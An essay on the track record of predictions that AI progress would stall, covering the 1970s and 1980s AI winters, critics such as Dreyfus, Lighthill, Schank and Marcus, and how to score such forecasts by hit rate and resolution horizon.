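# How often predictions that AI would stall have been right

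## What it means to count predictions that AI would stall

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to build machines that can do things people need intelligence to do, such as prove a theorem, translate a letter or recognise a face. Historians usually date the field from a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956, and critics have doubted it for nearly as long. Since the 1960s, some of those critics and some worried insiders have predicted that progress would slow sharply, stop or reverse.

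People tend to ask how often predictions that AI would stall have been right because someone has just made a new one. A sensible starting estimate for the new prediction is the share of similar earlier predictions that came true, which forecasters call a base rate. But people cite two different base rates, and they support opposite conclusions.

Some writers hold that such predictions always fail. *But won't we run out of data*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book on the dangers of superhuman AI, claims that people have been forecasting an "AI winter" for a decade and have kept being wrong. In *Why Deep Learning Hasn't Hit a Wall*, the journalist Garrison Lovely (2026) counts at least three "walls" that headlines have announced since 2022, while measured capability kept rising.

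The other camp answers that AI has had winters before, meaning periods of reduced funding and interest. The essay *The Prospect of an AI Winter* treats the past ones as "something of a precedent". In *Implications for AI Research*, the AI researcher Ted Senator (2026) complains that his colleagues know very little about the earlier busts, and he uses the one that followed the 1980s boom to project how the present boom might end.

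The slogan "AI has had winters before" is about how often winters come, and the usual answer is two in seventy years. "Such predictions always fail" is about how often the people who predict a stall turn out to be right. Both can be true. If critics predict a stall every year and a stall begins twice in seventy years, most of the predictions are wrong even though the winters are real. If only a handful of critics had spoken up, each shortly before a downturn, the same two winters would have given them an excellent record. Working out the success rate therefore requires counting the predictions, not just the winters.

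The record of past predictions can be applied to many new ones. Huxiu's *我们研究了914家AI公司，重新理解了泡沫* (2026), a Chinese study of 914 AI companies and the outcomes of past bubbles, lists 58 public warnings of an AI bubble from central banks, international organisations and investment firms in 2025 and 2026, compared with fewer than ten in the decade before. The consultant Wells Stringham's *Investor skepticism won’t end the AI era. It will fix it* (2026) reports that 52 percent of fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one of the biggest companies building AI infrastructure to announce a spending cut within six months. A year earlier, a writer at Fortune (2025) quoted a colleague, Jeremy Kahn, who saw "a few autumnal signs", judging by past AI winters.

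### Two winters and three booms

Luke Muehlhauser (2016) read several histories of AI for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and tracked down many old forecasts in their original context. He places the peak of AI hype between 1956 and 1973. In 1957 Herbert Simon, one of the field's founders, said that a computer would be the world's chess champion within ten years, but it took forty. In 1967 Marvin Minsky, another founder, expected the problem of creating artificial intelligence to be "substantially solved" within a generation. Muehlhauser also found that later writers exaggerate the hype. Minsky denied having said the most extravagant line of the period, a 1970 magazine quotation in which he promises a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

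AI research suffered a series of setbacks in the 1960s and 1970s. In 1966 an advisory committee told the US government that nobody had produced a machine translation of general scientific text and that there was no immediate prospect of one, and the government stopped funding the work. In 1969 Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that the perceptron, an early and very simple program that learned to sort examples into categories, could not learn some elementary distinctions. In 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill gave the British authorities a harsh report on the whole field. American defence money, on which the leading laboratories depended, also grew scarce. This first AI winter is conventionally dated from 1974 to 1980.

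The second boom rested on expert systems, programs that apply long lists of if-then rules which engineers write after interviewing specialists. One of them, R1, configured computer orders at the Digital Equipment Corporation and by 1986 was saving the company an estimated $40 million a year. Senator puts commercial investment at around $1 billion in 1985 alone. But expert systems were unreliable on cases near the edge of their rules, could not learn, and cost a great deal to maintain. The specialised computers built to run them lost out to cheaper general-purpose machines, and the market for those specialised computers collapsed in 1987. The second winter is conventionally dated from 1987 to 1993, though historians dispute the boundaries of both winters and some doubt that the first one happened at all. Melanie Mitchell (2021) recalls in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think* that when she finished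 her doctorate in 1990, people advised her to leave the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications. Toosi, Saboury and colleagues (2022) write in *A Brief History of AI* that the field essentially fell apart twice, both times after a period of popular success.

The third boom is the present one, and the conventional account has no third winter so far. The boom began in 2012, when a breakthrough in computer vision showed the value of deep learning, which means training neural networks (webs of simple connected units, loosely inspired by the brain) with many layers on large amounts of data. Since 2020 the leading form of deep learning has been the large language model, which learns to predict the next word across an enormous body of text and can then answer questions, write programs and carry out long tasks. Senator counted the papers at a major AI conference whose titles mention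 such models and found one in 2022, two in 2023, 72 in 2024 and 264 in 2025. Corporate investment in AI passed $252 billion in 2024.

### Hits, misses and predictions still open

A *stall prediction* is a dated public statement that AI progress will slow sharply, stop or reverse, across the field or in its leading approach. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of the leading approach, made a well-known stall prediction in March 2022, when he wrote in an essay that deep learning was hitting a wall.

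A stall prediction is a *hit* if the predicted stall happens within the time allowed, and a *miss* if that time runs out with no stall. In 1984 the AI researcher Drew McDermott asked colleagues to suppose that in five years funding had collapsed and no one could get money for anything connected with AI. Mitchell notes that a new AI winter set in about five years later. McDermott's remark can therefore be counted as a hit, though a strict counter might call it a warning and leave it out because he said "suppose". Marcus's essay is a miss if it is allowed two years, because GPT-4, a much stronger language model than its predecessors, came out one year later and the measured trend did not slow.

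The time allowed is the *resolution horizon*. Sometimes the author states it, as McDermott did, but more often the person counting has to set it, and the choice can change the result. Mitchell wrote in mid-2021 that the cycle of springs and winters was likely to continue, but gave no date. With a five-year horizon, her prediction became a miss in mid-2026, but with a fifteen-year horizon it is an *unresolved prediction*, one whose horizon has not yet ended, and will remain so until 2036. The fund managers' forecast of a spending cut is also unresolved until May 2027.

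Some statements sound like stall predictions but can't be scored as right or wrong. In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks (2026) compares machine learning with steam power, which transformed the world for some two hundred years and then stopped being the best answer to new problems. He writes that current techniques "may run out of steam" and adds that nobody knows when. This can't be scored because it is compatible with any future.

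With these terms in place, the *hit rate* is simple arithmetic:

hit rate = hits / (hits + misses)

The hit rate excludes unresolved predictions, but their number should be reported with it, especially when many of the predictions are recent. Suppose a collection of 30 stall predictions contains 6 hits, 14 misses and 10 that are still unresolved. The hit rate is 6/20, or 30 percent. Counting the unresolved predictions as misses would wrongly lower it to 6/30, or 20 percent. If all 10 later came true, the rate would rise to 16/30, or about 53 percent.

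A prediction that AI will stall by a given deadline can be proven right before the deadline, but it can be proven wrong only once the deadline has passed. Counting successes as they happen, while failures are still pending, therefore overstates the hit rate. Counting each prediction only after its deadline, even if it came true early, avoids this bias.

A *base rate* is the hit rate of a whole class of predictions, used as the starting estimate for a new prediction of the same kind. With the invented figures above, a reader would start by giving a new stall prediction a 30 percent chance of being right and adjust from there. The difficulty is deciding which predictions are of the same kind. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that the old winters no longer belong to the same class as anything that could happen now, because public bodies funded AI then and lost patience when they saw no results,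 whereas private investors and paying customers support it today. This fits the first winter fairly well but the second badly, because IBM, General Motors and other large firms were building expert systems in the 1980s, and a commercial market was among the first things to collapse.

### "It will stall" and "it is far off"

Many sceptics have said that human-level AI, a machine that can match people in all areas, is a long way off, but have never predicted a stall. A stall prediction is about the speed of progress, which can be fast even when the goal is distant.

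A 1972 survey shows how easily one could confuse a prediction that human-level AI is far off with a prediction that progress will soon stall. Of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near the field, 27 percent expected human-level systems within 20 years, 32 percent in 20 to 50 years, and 42 percent in more than 50. The survey didn't ask about the next few years, so the last group, though pessimistic for their time, should not be credited with predicting the AI winter that began two years later.

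The converse happened in the 1980s. Muehlhauser's impression is that after about 1973 few experts discussed human-level AI as a medium-term possibility. Expert systems still boomed, because investors wanted useful narrow products and did not need a thinking machine. Much the same was true early in the deep-learning boom, when the field was growing very quickly but most surveyed researchers thought human-level AI was decades away. Mitchell cites surveys from 2016 and 2018 in which the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance of human-level AI by a date between 2040 and 2060.

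A forecast of slow progress is also not a prediction that AI will stall. Benjamin Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared forecasts with what happened over the following 18 months and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. The worst underestimates came from the general public and from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in predicting world events. Todd's own forecast was also too slow, even though he had expected every main driver of progress to continue through 2028. Counting forecasts like his as failed stall predictions would make the sceptics' record look worse than it is.

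Counting missed deadlines as evidence of a stall makes the doubters look more accurate than they were, because a technology can improve every year and still miss every target date. Huxiu's study contains 239 public promises about AI with a definite target year, and companies and researchers kept only about 10 percent of them on time. For self-driving cars, they kept 6 out of 95. Doubters who predicted only that these promises would miss their dates would have been right about nine times out of ten.

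The same author often makes both kinds of claim. Mitchell, for example, argues that human-level AI is harder than researchers think, and she also expects the winters to return. Only the second claim belongs in the count. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, the philosopher Dan Williams (2026) makes a similar distinction between two parts of optimists' claims about superintelligence, the direction in which AI is heading and its speed and scale. A reader can accept the direction and reject the timetable without expecting progress to stop.

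### Why there is no agreed figure

Nobody appears to have published a complete count of stall predictions. There are partial tallies, such as Luu's *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, which covers a single prominent critic. These tallies disagree, mostly because of four choices that each counter makes before scoring any predictions.

Anyone counting these predictions has to make four choices. The first is what counts as a prediction, including whether to admit a "may", a "suppose" or a headline that ends in a question mark. The second is what counts as a stall. Huxiu reports that private funding for computer vision fell by 67 percent and funding for AI in business software by 86 percent, while private investment in AI as a whole never halved for long. Those figures could support a prediction that computer vision would stall, but not one that AI as a whole would.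 The third is how long to wait before judging a prediction, since a longer wait can turn a miss into an open case, as with Mitchell's sentence from 2021. The fourth is where to look, because recent headlines contain a very different set of predictions from the research papers and government reports of the 1960s and 1970s.

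## The view that the sceptics were often right, from 1961 to 2008

The sceptics were right most often when the field was most confident. In the 1960s some of its leaders promised machines as capable as people within a generation, and a few critics correctly replied that the methods of the day would not produce them. In the early 1980s, when companies were investing heavily in expert systems, some senior researchers said that expectations had exceeded what the technology could do. By 1987 the market was collapsing.

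How much credit the sceptics deserve depends on what each of them wrote or said at the time. Several predicted less than later writers say they did, and the man who gave the most quoted description of a coming AI winter immediately added that he did not expect one.

### Pierce and Shannon, 1961 and 1963

In the spring of 1961 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) marked its centenary with a series of lectures on computing, published in Greenberger's *Computers and the world of the future* (1962). One speaker, John Pierce, the executive director of research at Bell Laboratories, admitted that he was no expert on computers and then described some things that AI programs did badly. John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, objected that Pierce's picture was static and rested on practices that were already going out of date, but did not persuade him. Marvin Minsky then offered to bet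 that an IBM 704, a room-sized computer of the 1950s, could read printed letters faster than a person if someone programmed it properly. Pierce asked how long he would have to wait and whether he would live to see it.

Muehlhauser thinks that with more than forty hours of study at the time, he would have ended up closer to Pierce than to Minsky. That reflects well on Pierce's judgment, but Pierce can't be credited with a correct prediction, because he told the audience that he did not know what was going to happen.

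Claude Shannon, the mathematician who founded information theory, spoke after Pierce and was more specific. He said computers were good at long calculations but bad at pattern recognition, judgment and insight. Efficient machines for translation or pattern recognition, he said, "may require a different type of computer than any we have today". He imagined one in which no single component had a simple job and the work was spread over many of them. This description has held up very well, because modern neural networks spread their work over many units in roughly this way, although they run on digital hardware. His remark is nearly impossible to score as a prediction of a stall, because he said "may" and gave no date.

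Shannon wrote in 1963 that simulating the brain's nerve cells was an important line of research, but that he did not expect spectacular results "within the next decade or two" unless there was a breakthrough in neurophysiology, the study of how nerve cells work. His forecast, which applies to early neural networks, was right whether it is judged in 1973 or 1983. Money for neural networks dwindled to almost nothing after 1969, and large-scale interest returned only in the mid-1980s.

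But the leading approach in 1963 was heuristic programming, not neural networks. A heuristic program searches through possible steps towards a solution and uses rules of thumb to decide which ones to try. In the same article Shannon expected "remarkable advances" in this approach over the next ten or twenty years. Since his doubts about neural networks concerned a side branch of the field, a strict count would leave his forecast out. He also thought that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came, but progress can be slow to reach that point without stalling.

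### Dreyfus, 1965

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher at MIT, went much further than Pierce or Shannon. In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965), a paper for the American research institute RAND, he described four areas of research in which early success on simple tasks was followed by diminishing returns and disappointment, though pattern recognition had less early success than the others.

Dreyfus took his evidence from four areas of research. In chess, a group at Los Alamos had produced a program in 1956 that played badly on a reduced board of six squares by six. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote, the only improvement seemed to be that programs now played badly on a full board. A program by Herbert Simon and two colleagues had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. In problem solving, Herbert Gelernter, who had built a program that proved theorems in geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly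 an expert would dispute that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory three years later, but by 1963 they were not doing so. In translation, five US government agencies had spent about $16 million over ten years and had learned mainly how complicated language is. In pattern recognition, one researcher had promised in 1957 that a device would read a whole page at a glance within about two years. Another later predicted a reliable print reader within five years, and in 1963 a third still saw no prospect of a versatile one.

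Dreyfus thought this slowdown had already happened, and he based his forecast on his explanation of it. He argued that people can tell what matters without checking everything. A chess player can notice an undefended rook without examining each piece in turn, because cues from all over the board, at the edge of awareness, draw the player's eye to it. Dreyfus called this "fringe consciousness". He thought people could also separate the essential features of a problem from the accidental ones, and leave a meaning vague until the situation required them to settle it. He argued that a digital computer could do none of this, because a programmer had to supply every fact as a separate and unambiguous item.

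He illustrated the point with a bet on a horse race. The horse's age, jockey and past performance are usually enough to choose a bet. But occasionally the race is decided by another fact, such as the horse being allergic to goldenrod or the jockey having just fought with the owner. A program would never finish examining every fact of this kind, but if it ignored them all, it would sometimes lose to a sensible human.

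Dreyfus then made separate forecasts for different kinds of task, which makes his predictions easier to test than those of most critics. He expected computers to do well at rote association, such as looking up words in a mechanical dictionary, and at simple formal tasks such as checkers and elementary logic. He expected only limited progress in complex formal systems such as chess. He thought digital computers could not handle everyday activities with no fixed rules, such as understanding a natural language or recognising varied and distorted patterns.

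He wavers on timing. About three-quarters of the way through the paper, he writes that the slowdown suggests "the boundary may be near". On the next page he promises to show that a boundary exists "near or far off". Twenty pages later the boundary "is near". He gives no year in any of these statements.

The paper was right if it is read as a forecast about the leading approach over the following ten years. According to the histories that Muehlhauser read, AI researchers had largely grasped by the mid-1970s at the latest that human-level AI would be very hard to build. Nils Nilsson, an AI researcher and historian of the field, recalled that researchers turned during that decade from general problem-solvers to specialised expert programs, partly because the general problem was so hard.

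The paper failed as a forecast about digital computers in general. Dreyfus wrote that there would always be games of chess that people could win and machines could not, but a computer beat the world champion in 1997. By the time of Wollowski's lecture slides *Alchemy and AI* (2024), neural networks outperformed people at game playing, translation and pattern recognition, three of the four areas in which Dreyfus had seen stagnation.

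How much this counts against Dreyfus depends on what he meant by "digital computer". Muehlhauser points out that Dreyfus often calls something impossible for a digital computer when he means impossible for one programmed with the methods of the time, which manipulated symbols according to explicit rules. Much of the paper holds up on this reading, but not all of it. Dreyfus also wrote that machines for informal tasks would have to be "entirely different from present digital computers". He considered simulating a brain on a digital computer but dismissed the idea, because nobody knew the equations and solving even the simplest ones would take far too long. He evidently thought, wrongly, that the hardware was part of the problem.

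### Later verdicts on Dreyfus

AI researchers took the paper badly. Seymour Papert, who worked with Minsky at MIT, drafted a long reply, *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*. One chapter, headed "Liars?", addressed the charge that Simon had hidden the difficulties with his chess program. Papert also arranged for Dreyfus to play a newer chess program, Mac Hack, and Dreyfus lost. His loss suggested that chess programs had improved soon after he called them stagnant, though it proved nothing about the limits of computers.

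Later writers disagree about Dreyfus. Pamela McCorduck's history of AI left Muehlhauser with the impression that Dreyfus had argued poorly, knew little about the state of the field and deserved to be ignored. Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who reviewed several famous AI predictions in 2014, judged him more favourably, as did the historians Daniel Crevier and Harvey Newquist. In Muehlhauser's summary, they think Dreyfus was right on many counts, in ways that look somewhat impressive in hindsight, but that he overstated some points and his tone did not help.

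Muehlhauser expected to agree with McCorduck because he had low hopes for Dreyfus, a philosopher who had written his dissertation on Heidegger. After reading Dreyfus's paper, he instead concluded that its criticisms of 1960s methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to the criticisms, and that those who did often misrepresented Dreyfus in ways anyone could detect by checking the paper.

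Muehlhauser's verdict deserves weight because he read the original paper and reached the opposite conclusion from the one he expected. He admits that he lacked the time to write out a detailed defence of his verdict, and that he cannot know how the paper would have seemed to someone who didn't know what happened in the next fifty years. His verdict is also only about Dreyfus's diagnosis of why the methods were limited, and a critic can be right about that without saying when progress will stop. Whether Dreyfus's prediction counts as correct therefore depends on a time horizon that later readers have to supply.

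### Translation, perceptrons and the Lighthill report

The outcome is clearest for machine translation. By 1964 the US National Research Council was worried about the lack of progress and had set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee, or ALPAC. Its chairman was John Pierce, who had declined to forecast anything at MIT three years earlier. In its 1966 report, the committee found no "immediate prospect" of success with general scientific text and judged machine translation slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation.

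This prediction covers a single application, and its only time frame is "immediate". It came true on any sensible reading of that word. It was also less daring than it looks, because specialists had already reached the same view. Anthony Oettinger, who produced the first mechanical dictionary in 1954, wrote in 1963 that the outlook was "grim" for anyone still hoping for high-quality, fully automatic translation. His laboratory at Harvard dropped its work on Russian and turned to English grammar.

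Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* (1969) is a stranger case because it is famous for a proof about one kind of machine, not a forecast. Its theorems, which remain true, concerned networks with a single layer of adjustable connections. The book comes closest to a prediction in a passing remark about networks with more layers. Minsky and Papert's intuition was that this extension would be sterile, and they called confirming or rejecting that judgment an important problem.

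The judgment looked sound for about fifteen years, because nobody in the 1960s knew how to train a network with several layers. In the 1980s researchers popularised backpropagation, which trains such networks by working out how much each connection contributed to an error and adjusting it accordingly. Networks with many layers later became the basis of deep learning. The remark is therefore one of the predictions that were right after ten years but wrong after fifty.

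James Lighthill's report contains the only prediction from this period that states a long time horizon. In 1972, Britain's Science Research Council asked Lighthill, a mathematician from outside AI, for a personal review of the field, partly because of quarrels within the AI department at Edinburgh, one of the largest in the world. The council published his review in 1973 alongside replies from other scientists.

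Lighthill divided the field into practical automation, the use of computers to study the brain and mind, and a "bridge" between them that consisted mostly of building robots. He saw some success in the first two, but none in the bridge. He blamed the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possibilities multiplies with every step. In a game with 30 possible moves at each turn, there are 810,000 ways to play the next four moves and about 656 billion ways to play the next eight. A method that works on a toy problem can therefore be useless on a real one. McCarthy, who debated Lighthill at the Royal Institution in May 1973, later complained that AI researchers had known about this problem from the beginning.

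Lighthill expected that within 25 years, by about 1998, automation would be ordinary engineering, the study of the mind would have merged with psychology and neurobiology, and researchers would have abandoned the "bridge" between the two, which included building robots. In the short run he seemed right. The British government ended its support for AI research in all but two universities, and by 1974 funding was scarce in the United States as well. By 1998, though, his forecast was half right at best. Some of the automation he discussed, such as machines that read printed characters, had become ordinary engineering. But people were still building robots and trying to give them common sense, and Britain had gone back to funding AI on a large scale in 1983.

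### The 1984 panel

The term "AI winter" dates from the second AI boom, and a discussion at the 1984 meeting of the American Association for Artificial Intelligence made it famous. *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985) contains a full transcript of that discussion. The transcript changes how the decade's best-known prediction of a stall should be scored.

The moderator, Drew McDermott of Yale, opened with his five-year scenario of a collapse in funding. In it, the Pentagon's Strategic Computing Initiative had failed, Japan had given up on its "fifth generation" of intelligent computers, and every AI start-up had gone under. He immediately added that he did not think this very likely, "nor even a milder version of it". He had described the worst case so that researchers would discipline themselves and prevent it. Much of it came to pass, which is why people treat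 the scenario as a forecast. It should not count as a correct prediction, because McDermott rejected it and wrongly forecast that a winter was unlikely.

Some accounts name the wrong McDermott. John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon University, who had built the expert system R1, also sat on the panel, but he argued against the fear of a winter. He described four things customers might have false expectations about: what AI systems could do, how much training their builders needed, how many projects would succeed, and how often the finished systems would make mistakes. He could not see why disappointment on any of these points would drive the money away, and thought customers would simply become better informed.

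Two other speakers were fairly cheerful. B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State University expected at most an "AI dusk", with a smaller and less fragile bubble, and thought the next four or five years would be among the most exciting ever in research. Ron Ohlander, who helped run AI funding at DARPA (the US military's research agency), expected a "shakeout" before long among AI hardware makers and expert-system companies, but thought government money would hold steady or grow. When an audience member reminded him that DARPA had cut speech research sharply in the 1970s and asked whether this could happen again, Ohlander said there was no chance of it.

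Roger Schank of Yale told the panel that a former student had asked him whether doomsday was coming, and that he had said yes. Young researchers were leaving hard problems to build products, and he thought the field would enter its "dark ages" without people willing to do science. He also explained how AI might lose its funding. Large companies were setting up AI groups and staffing them with people who had barely studied the subject. Those groups would deliver less than their employers expected, and the companies' presidents would then complain to top Defense Department officials that they had spent millions on AI and had nothing to show for it.

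Schank gave no date, but his prediction was clearly right if we allow it about five years. The market for specialised AI computers collapsed in 1987, the Strategic Computing Initiative cancelled new spending on AI in 1988, and by the early 1990s most of the companies selling those computers and their software had failed. Ohlander was right about the companies but wrong about the government. The other panellists who made forecasts expected something milder than what happened. Only one of the six speakers clearly saw the winter coming, though people cite the panel as evidence that insiders did.

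Minsky was not on the panel, although his name often appears beside Schank's. He and Schank complained together in Fortune magazine the same year, in an article that Muehlhauser quotes at length. They said that expert systems were largely based on twenty-year-old programming techniques, which had become practical only because computing power was cheaper, and that significant advances would have to wait for new breakthroughs in programming. Their claim was about the leading approach and had no date. It fits what happened, since expert systems did disappoint and the next big boom came from neural networks. But it is much weaker than a prediction of collapse, because a technique can keep earning money for years without new ideas.

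In 1982 Patrick Winston, a leading AI researcher at MIT, told the same magazine that he worried a fad would create romantic expectations and end in great disappointment, as had happened before. Anyone who counts worries as predictions would have to count his as correct too.

### The misses, and the thin years after 1984

Other sceptics from these decades are rarely quoted with admiration now. Mortimer Taube, a librarian, published one of the earliest book-length attacks on AI in 1961. He first argued that machine intelligence was impossible because of Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that any consistent set of formal rules rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. Muehlhauser, who stopped reading the book after four chapters, replies that the human brain is intelligent without violating the theorem, so it is hard to see why a machine could not be. Taube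 also argued that computers cannot translate because translation requires intuition, which they cannot have, since the words of two languages do not match one to one. He seemed to think machine learning was impossible too, though he admitted that some programs had already learned to play checkers.

Strictly speaking, Taube's "impossible" is a claim about where AI can end up, so a count of predictions that AI would stall could leave him out. But anyone who credits Dreyfus for arguing that natural language was beyond digital computers also has to count Taube, who said much the same about translation four years earlier. Computers now translate well, so Taube was wrong, and so was Dreyfus if his paper is read literally.

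Dreyfus returned to the subject with his brother Stuart during the expert-systems boom. The theme of Dreyfus and Dreyfus (1984), *Mindless Machines*, was that computers do not think like experts "and never will". This claim can't be counted as a hit, because no date can prove a "never" right, although a single good machine could prove it wrong. Many companies did abandon their expert systems in the 1990s, but the claim was not a prediction about whether or when companies would stop buying them.

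Dated stall predictions are very hard to find after 1984. Muehlhauser concentrated on the 1950s and 1960s, and he lists the hype and pessimism of the following four decades among the subjects for further research. Even for the early years, Shannon and possibly McCarthy were the only AI scientists he could identify who were pessimistic about rapid progress before 1968. Most early publications do not mention the pace of progress, and he suspects that doubters had less reason to write about it than enthusiasts did.

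"Avoiding Another AI Winter", a 2008 editorial by the computer scientist James Hendler, is the obvious candidate for a prediction of a stall from the end of the period. As the title suggests, it warned of a winter that the field could still avoid. If it counts as a prediction at all, it was wrong, because the deep-learning boom began four years later.

This gap probably makes the sceptics look more accurate than they were. By the usual dating, no new AI winter began between 1988 and 2008. Anyone who predicted in 1995 or 2003 that one was about to begin would have been wrong, and historians would have had little reason to remember the prediction. The missing predictions are therefore more likely to have been wrong than right.

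### Did the sceptics cause the slowdowns?

Some of the sceptics had power over the research they were making predictions about. When a committee tells a government that a line of research is not worth the money, and the government then stops funding it, the result shows the committee's influence more than its foresight. ALPAC's report ended US government funding for machine translation, and the British government based its cuts on Lighthill's report. *Perceptrons* had no official authority, but Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who wrote it, were among the most respected people in the field, and funding for neural networks dried up soon after it appeared.

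The objection is strong if a stall means a loss of funding. It is less convincing if a stall means a loss of technical progress, because progress in machine translation slowed before funding fell. Researchers had spent ten years and many millions of dollars before the committee reported, and Oettinger had already given up on the main goal. ALPAC was right about the state of the technique, whatever the government did next. The slow progress in the following years is much weaker evidence in its favour, because the main funder in the United States had stopped paying for research that could have proved the committee wrong.

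Of the sceptical works, *Perceptrons* has the worst record. Neural networks in 1969 lacked a good way to train several layers, and the book discouraged people from looking for one. Its prediction failed once researchers had such a method. It may have seemed right until then largely because so few people were trying.

Lighthill plainly helped to cause the downturn in Britain. American funding would probably have fallen without his report, which added to doubts that DARPA already had. The Mansfield Amendment of 1969 had required the agency to fund research with a direct military purpose. In 1974 DARPA also cancelled a speech-recognition contract worth $3 million a year, because its officials felt that the researchers had misled them about what the system would do.

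Dreyfus and Schank probably did little to cause the stalls they predicted. Dreyfus controlled no budget, and the people he criticised mostly ignored him or laughed at him. Schank had his own company and good reason to want the boom to last. The hardware market also collapsed partly because cheaper general-purpose computers caught up with the specialised ones, which was not how Schank had described it happening. His warning is therefore unlikely to have caused the collapse, but it also showed less foresight.

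A warning can also prevent what it predicts. Drew McDermott wanted researchers to lower expectations so that the winter would never arrive. If that had worked, anyone who had sincerely predicted a winter in 1984 would now be recorded as wrong, even if the prediction had been sound when it was made. Nobody can say how many forgotten sceptics were wrong for this reason. The warnings people remember seem mostly to have helped bring about the stalls they predicted. The predictions that best survive this objection are those of Dreyfus in 1965 and Schank in 1984, neither of whom said when the stall would come.

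## The view that stall predictions nearly always fail, from 2012 to 2026

No AI winter has begun since deep learning took over the field in 2012, although people have predicted a stall almost every year since late 2017. Some of them held senior posts at the largest technology companies. After each prediction the systems improved, sometimes at things the critic had listed as out of reach. In an argument with Gary Marcus, the blogger Scott Alexander (2022) wrote that for about ten years everyone had expected making neural networks larger to stop working, and it had kept working.

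This record is the best reason to give a new stall prediction little weight. But it is less clear-cut than it sounds, because several of the best-known predictions were about one task or method, and most had no date.

The earliest candidate for a stall prediction is a 2012 New Yorker piece in which Marcus wrote that deep learning was "only part of the larger challenge of building intelligent machines", since it had no obvious way to represent cause and effect or to draw logical inferences. Five years later he cited the piece as an early anticipation of a wall, but the passage he quoted from it describes what the technique could not do and does not forecast how fast the field would move.

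### Chollet and Marcus, 2017 and 2018

On 18 December 2017 François Chollet, the Google engineer who wrote Keras, a popular library for building neural networks, said that "we've entered diminishing returns territory in 2016-2017". He said this applied to most of the problems that deep learning had transformed, such as vision and speech. He was describing the previous two years, not predicting what would follow.

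Chollet was largely right about image recognition. Researchers had competed for five years on ImageNet, a huge collection of labelled photographs, and by 2017 the best programs had more or less solved the contest, leaving little room for improvement. The next big advances came in language. His remark would be wrong as a prediction about AI in general, but he did not make that broader claim.

Marcus (2018) opened *Deep Learning*, a 27-page critique, with Chollet's remark and added that deep learning "may well be approaching a wall". He listed ten weaknesses, including that it needed far more examples than a child does, transferred poorly from one task to another, could not tell causes from correlations, and was easy to fool.

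Marcus attributed most of these to a single fault, which he had first found in experiments in 1997. He had trained small networks to copy numbers written in binary, using only even numbers as examples. The networks then copied some even numbers they had never seen, but failed on every odd one, answering 14, for example, when given 15. Odd numbers end in 1 in binary, and no training example had ended that way. He concluded that neural networks can fill in gaps between the examples they know but cannot go beyond them.

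The paper is mostly about such limits, and Marcus wrote that deep learning was not likely to disappear. Only two passages concern the pace of progress. One is the sentence about the wall, which is hedged with "may well" and has no date. In the other, Marcus warned that if driverless cars disappointed people after so many promises, the whole field "could be in for a sharp downturn, both in popularity and funding".

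The condition in Marcus's warning came true. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) reviewed 21 forecasts about driverless cars that he had collected in March 2017. Twelve had passed their dates, and none of the 21 had come true. In December 2020 Uber gave away its self-driving division along with $400 million in cash. Marcus feared that money and interest would then drain out of AI as a whole, but they did not. He was not strictly wrong, because he had written only that this "could" happen.

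Some of his claims about limits turned out to be wrong too. He said that some questions lay outside the scope of deep learning, such as whether you can make a salad out of a polyester shirt, or how to fix a bicycle with a rope caught in its spokes. "No training set will tell us that," he wrote of the bicycle. Language models trained on large amounts of ordinary text now answer both questions.

### Piekniewski's winter, 2018

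Filip Piekniewski, a researcher in computer vision, made the plainest stall prediction of the period. He published his blog post *AI winter is well on its way* on 28 May 2018. It drew nearly a quarter of a million views, and VentureBeat (2018) reprinted it. His prediction covered deep learning and "probably" AI in general. He compared an AI winter to a stock market crash, which is "almost certain" to happen at some point but which nobody can time, and he thought the winter would come "perhaps sooner rather than later".

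Some of Piekniewski's evidence was thin. He counted how often Andrew Ng, a prominent enthusiast for deep learning, posted on Twitter, and found that the rate fell from 0.8 posts a day in 2016 to 0.26 in early 2018. He also took Yann LeCun's move from head of research at Facebook to chief AI scientist as a hint that corporate interest was winding down.

His argument about scale was more serious. AlexNet, the network that started the boom in 2012, had about 60 million parameters, the adjustable numbers a network learns. He asked whether researchers could train a network a thousand times larger and get qualitatively better results, and answered, "Apparently not." He argued that networks for recognising images had levelled off at about a hundred times AlexNet's computing power. More computing power would help little without at least ten times more data, and in practice only simulated games could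 supply that.

Piekniewski overlooked text, which the internet holds in enormous supply and which needs no human labels when a network learns by predicting the next word. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, had on the order of 100 billion parameters, well over a thousand times as many as AlexNet. OpenAI reported that it could translate, answer questions and do three-digit arithmetic, although nobody had planned those abilities. But GPT-3's design was quite different from AlexNet's, so he was correct that enlarging AlexNet alone would not have been enough.

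Piekniewski correctly expected driverless cars to arrive later than companies promised. Popular Science's *Another AI winter could usher in a dark period for artificial intelligence* (2018) listed promised dates of 2018 for Tesla, 2019 for General Motors and 2021 for Ford. He was wrong, however, to treat the delays as the first sign that the whole field was stalling.

In a follow-up that October, *AI winter* (2018), Piekniewski explained that he had not predicted an immediate fall in enthusiasm, since hype lags behind reality. He also quoted a new and broader remark by Chollet that about a hundred times as many people were working on deep learning as in 2014, and that progress was the slowest in five years. GPT-2 came out four months later. Piekniewski was "pretty certain" that "software 2.0", the idea of training programs instead of writing them by hand, would go the way of Japan's fifth-generation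 computers. He also noted in passing that no AI had yet beaten the old video game Montezuma's Revenge, but three days later he added that OpenAI had done it.

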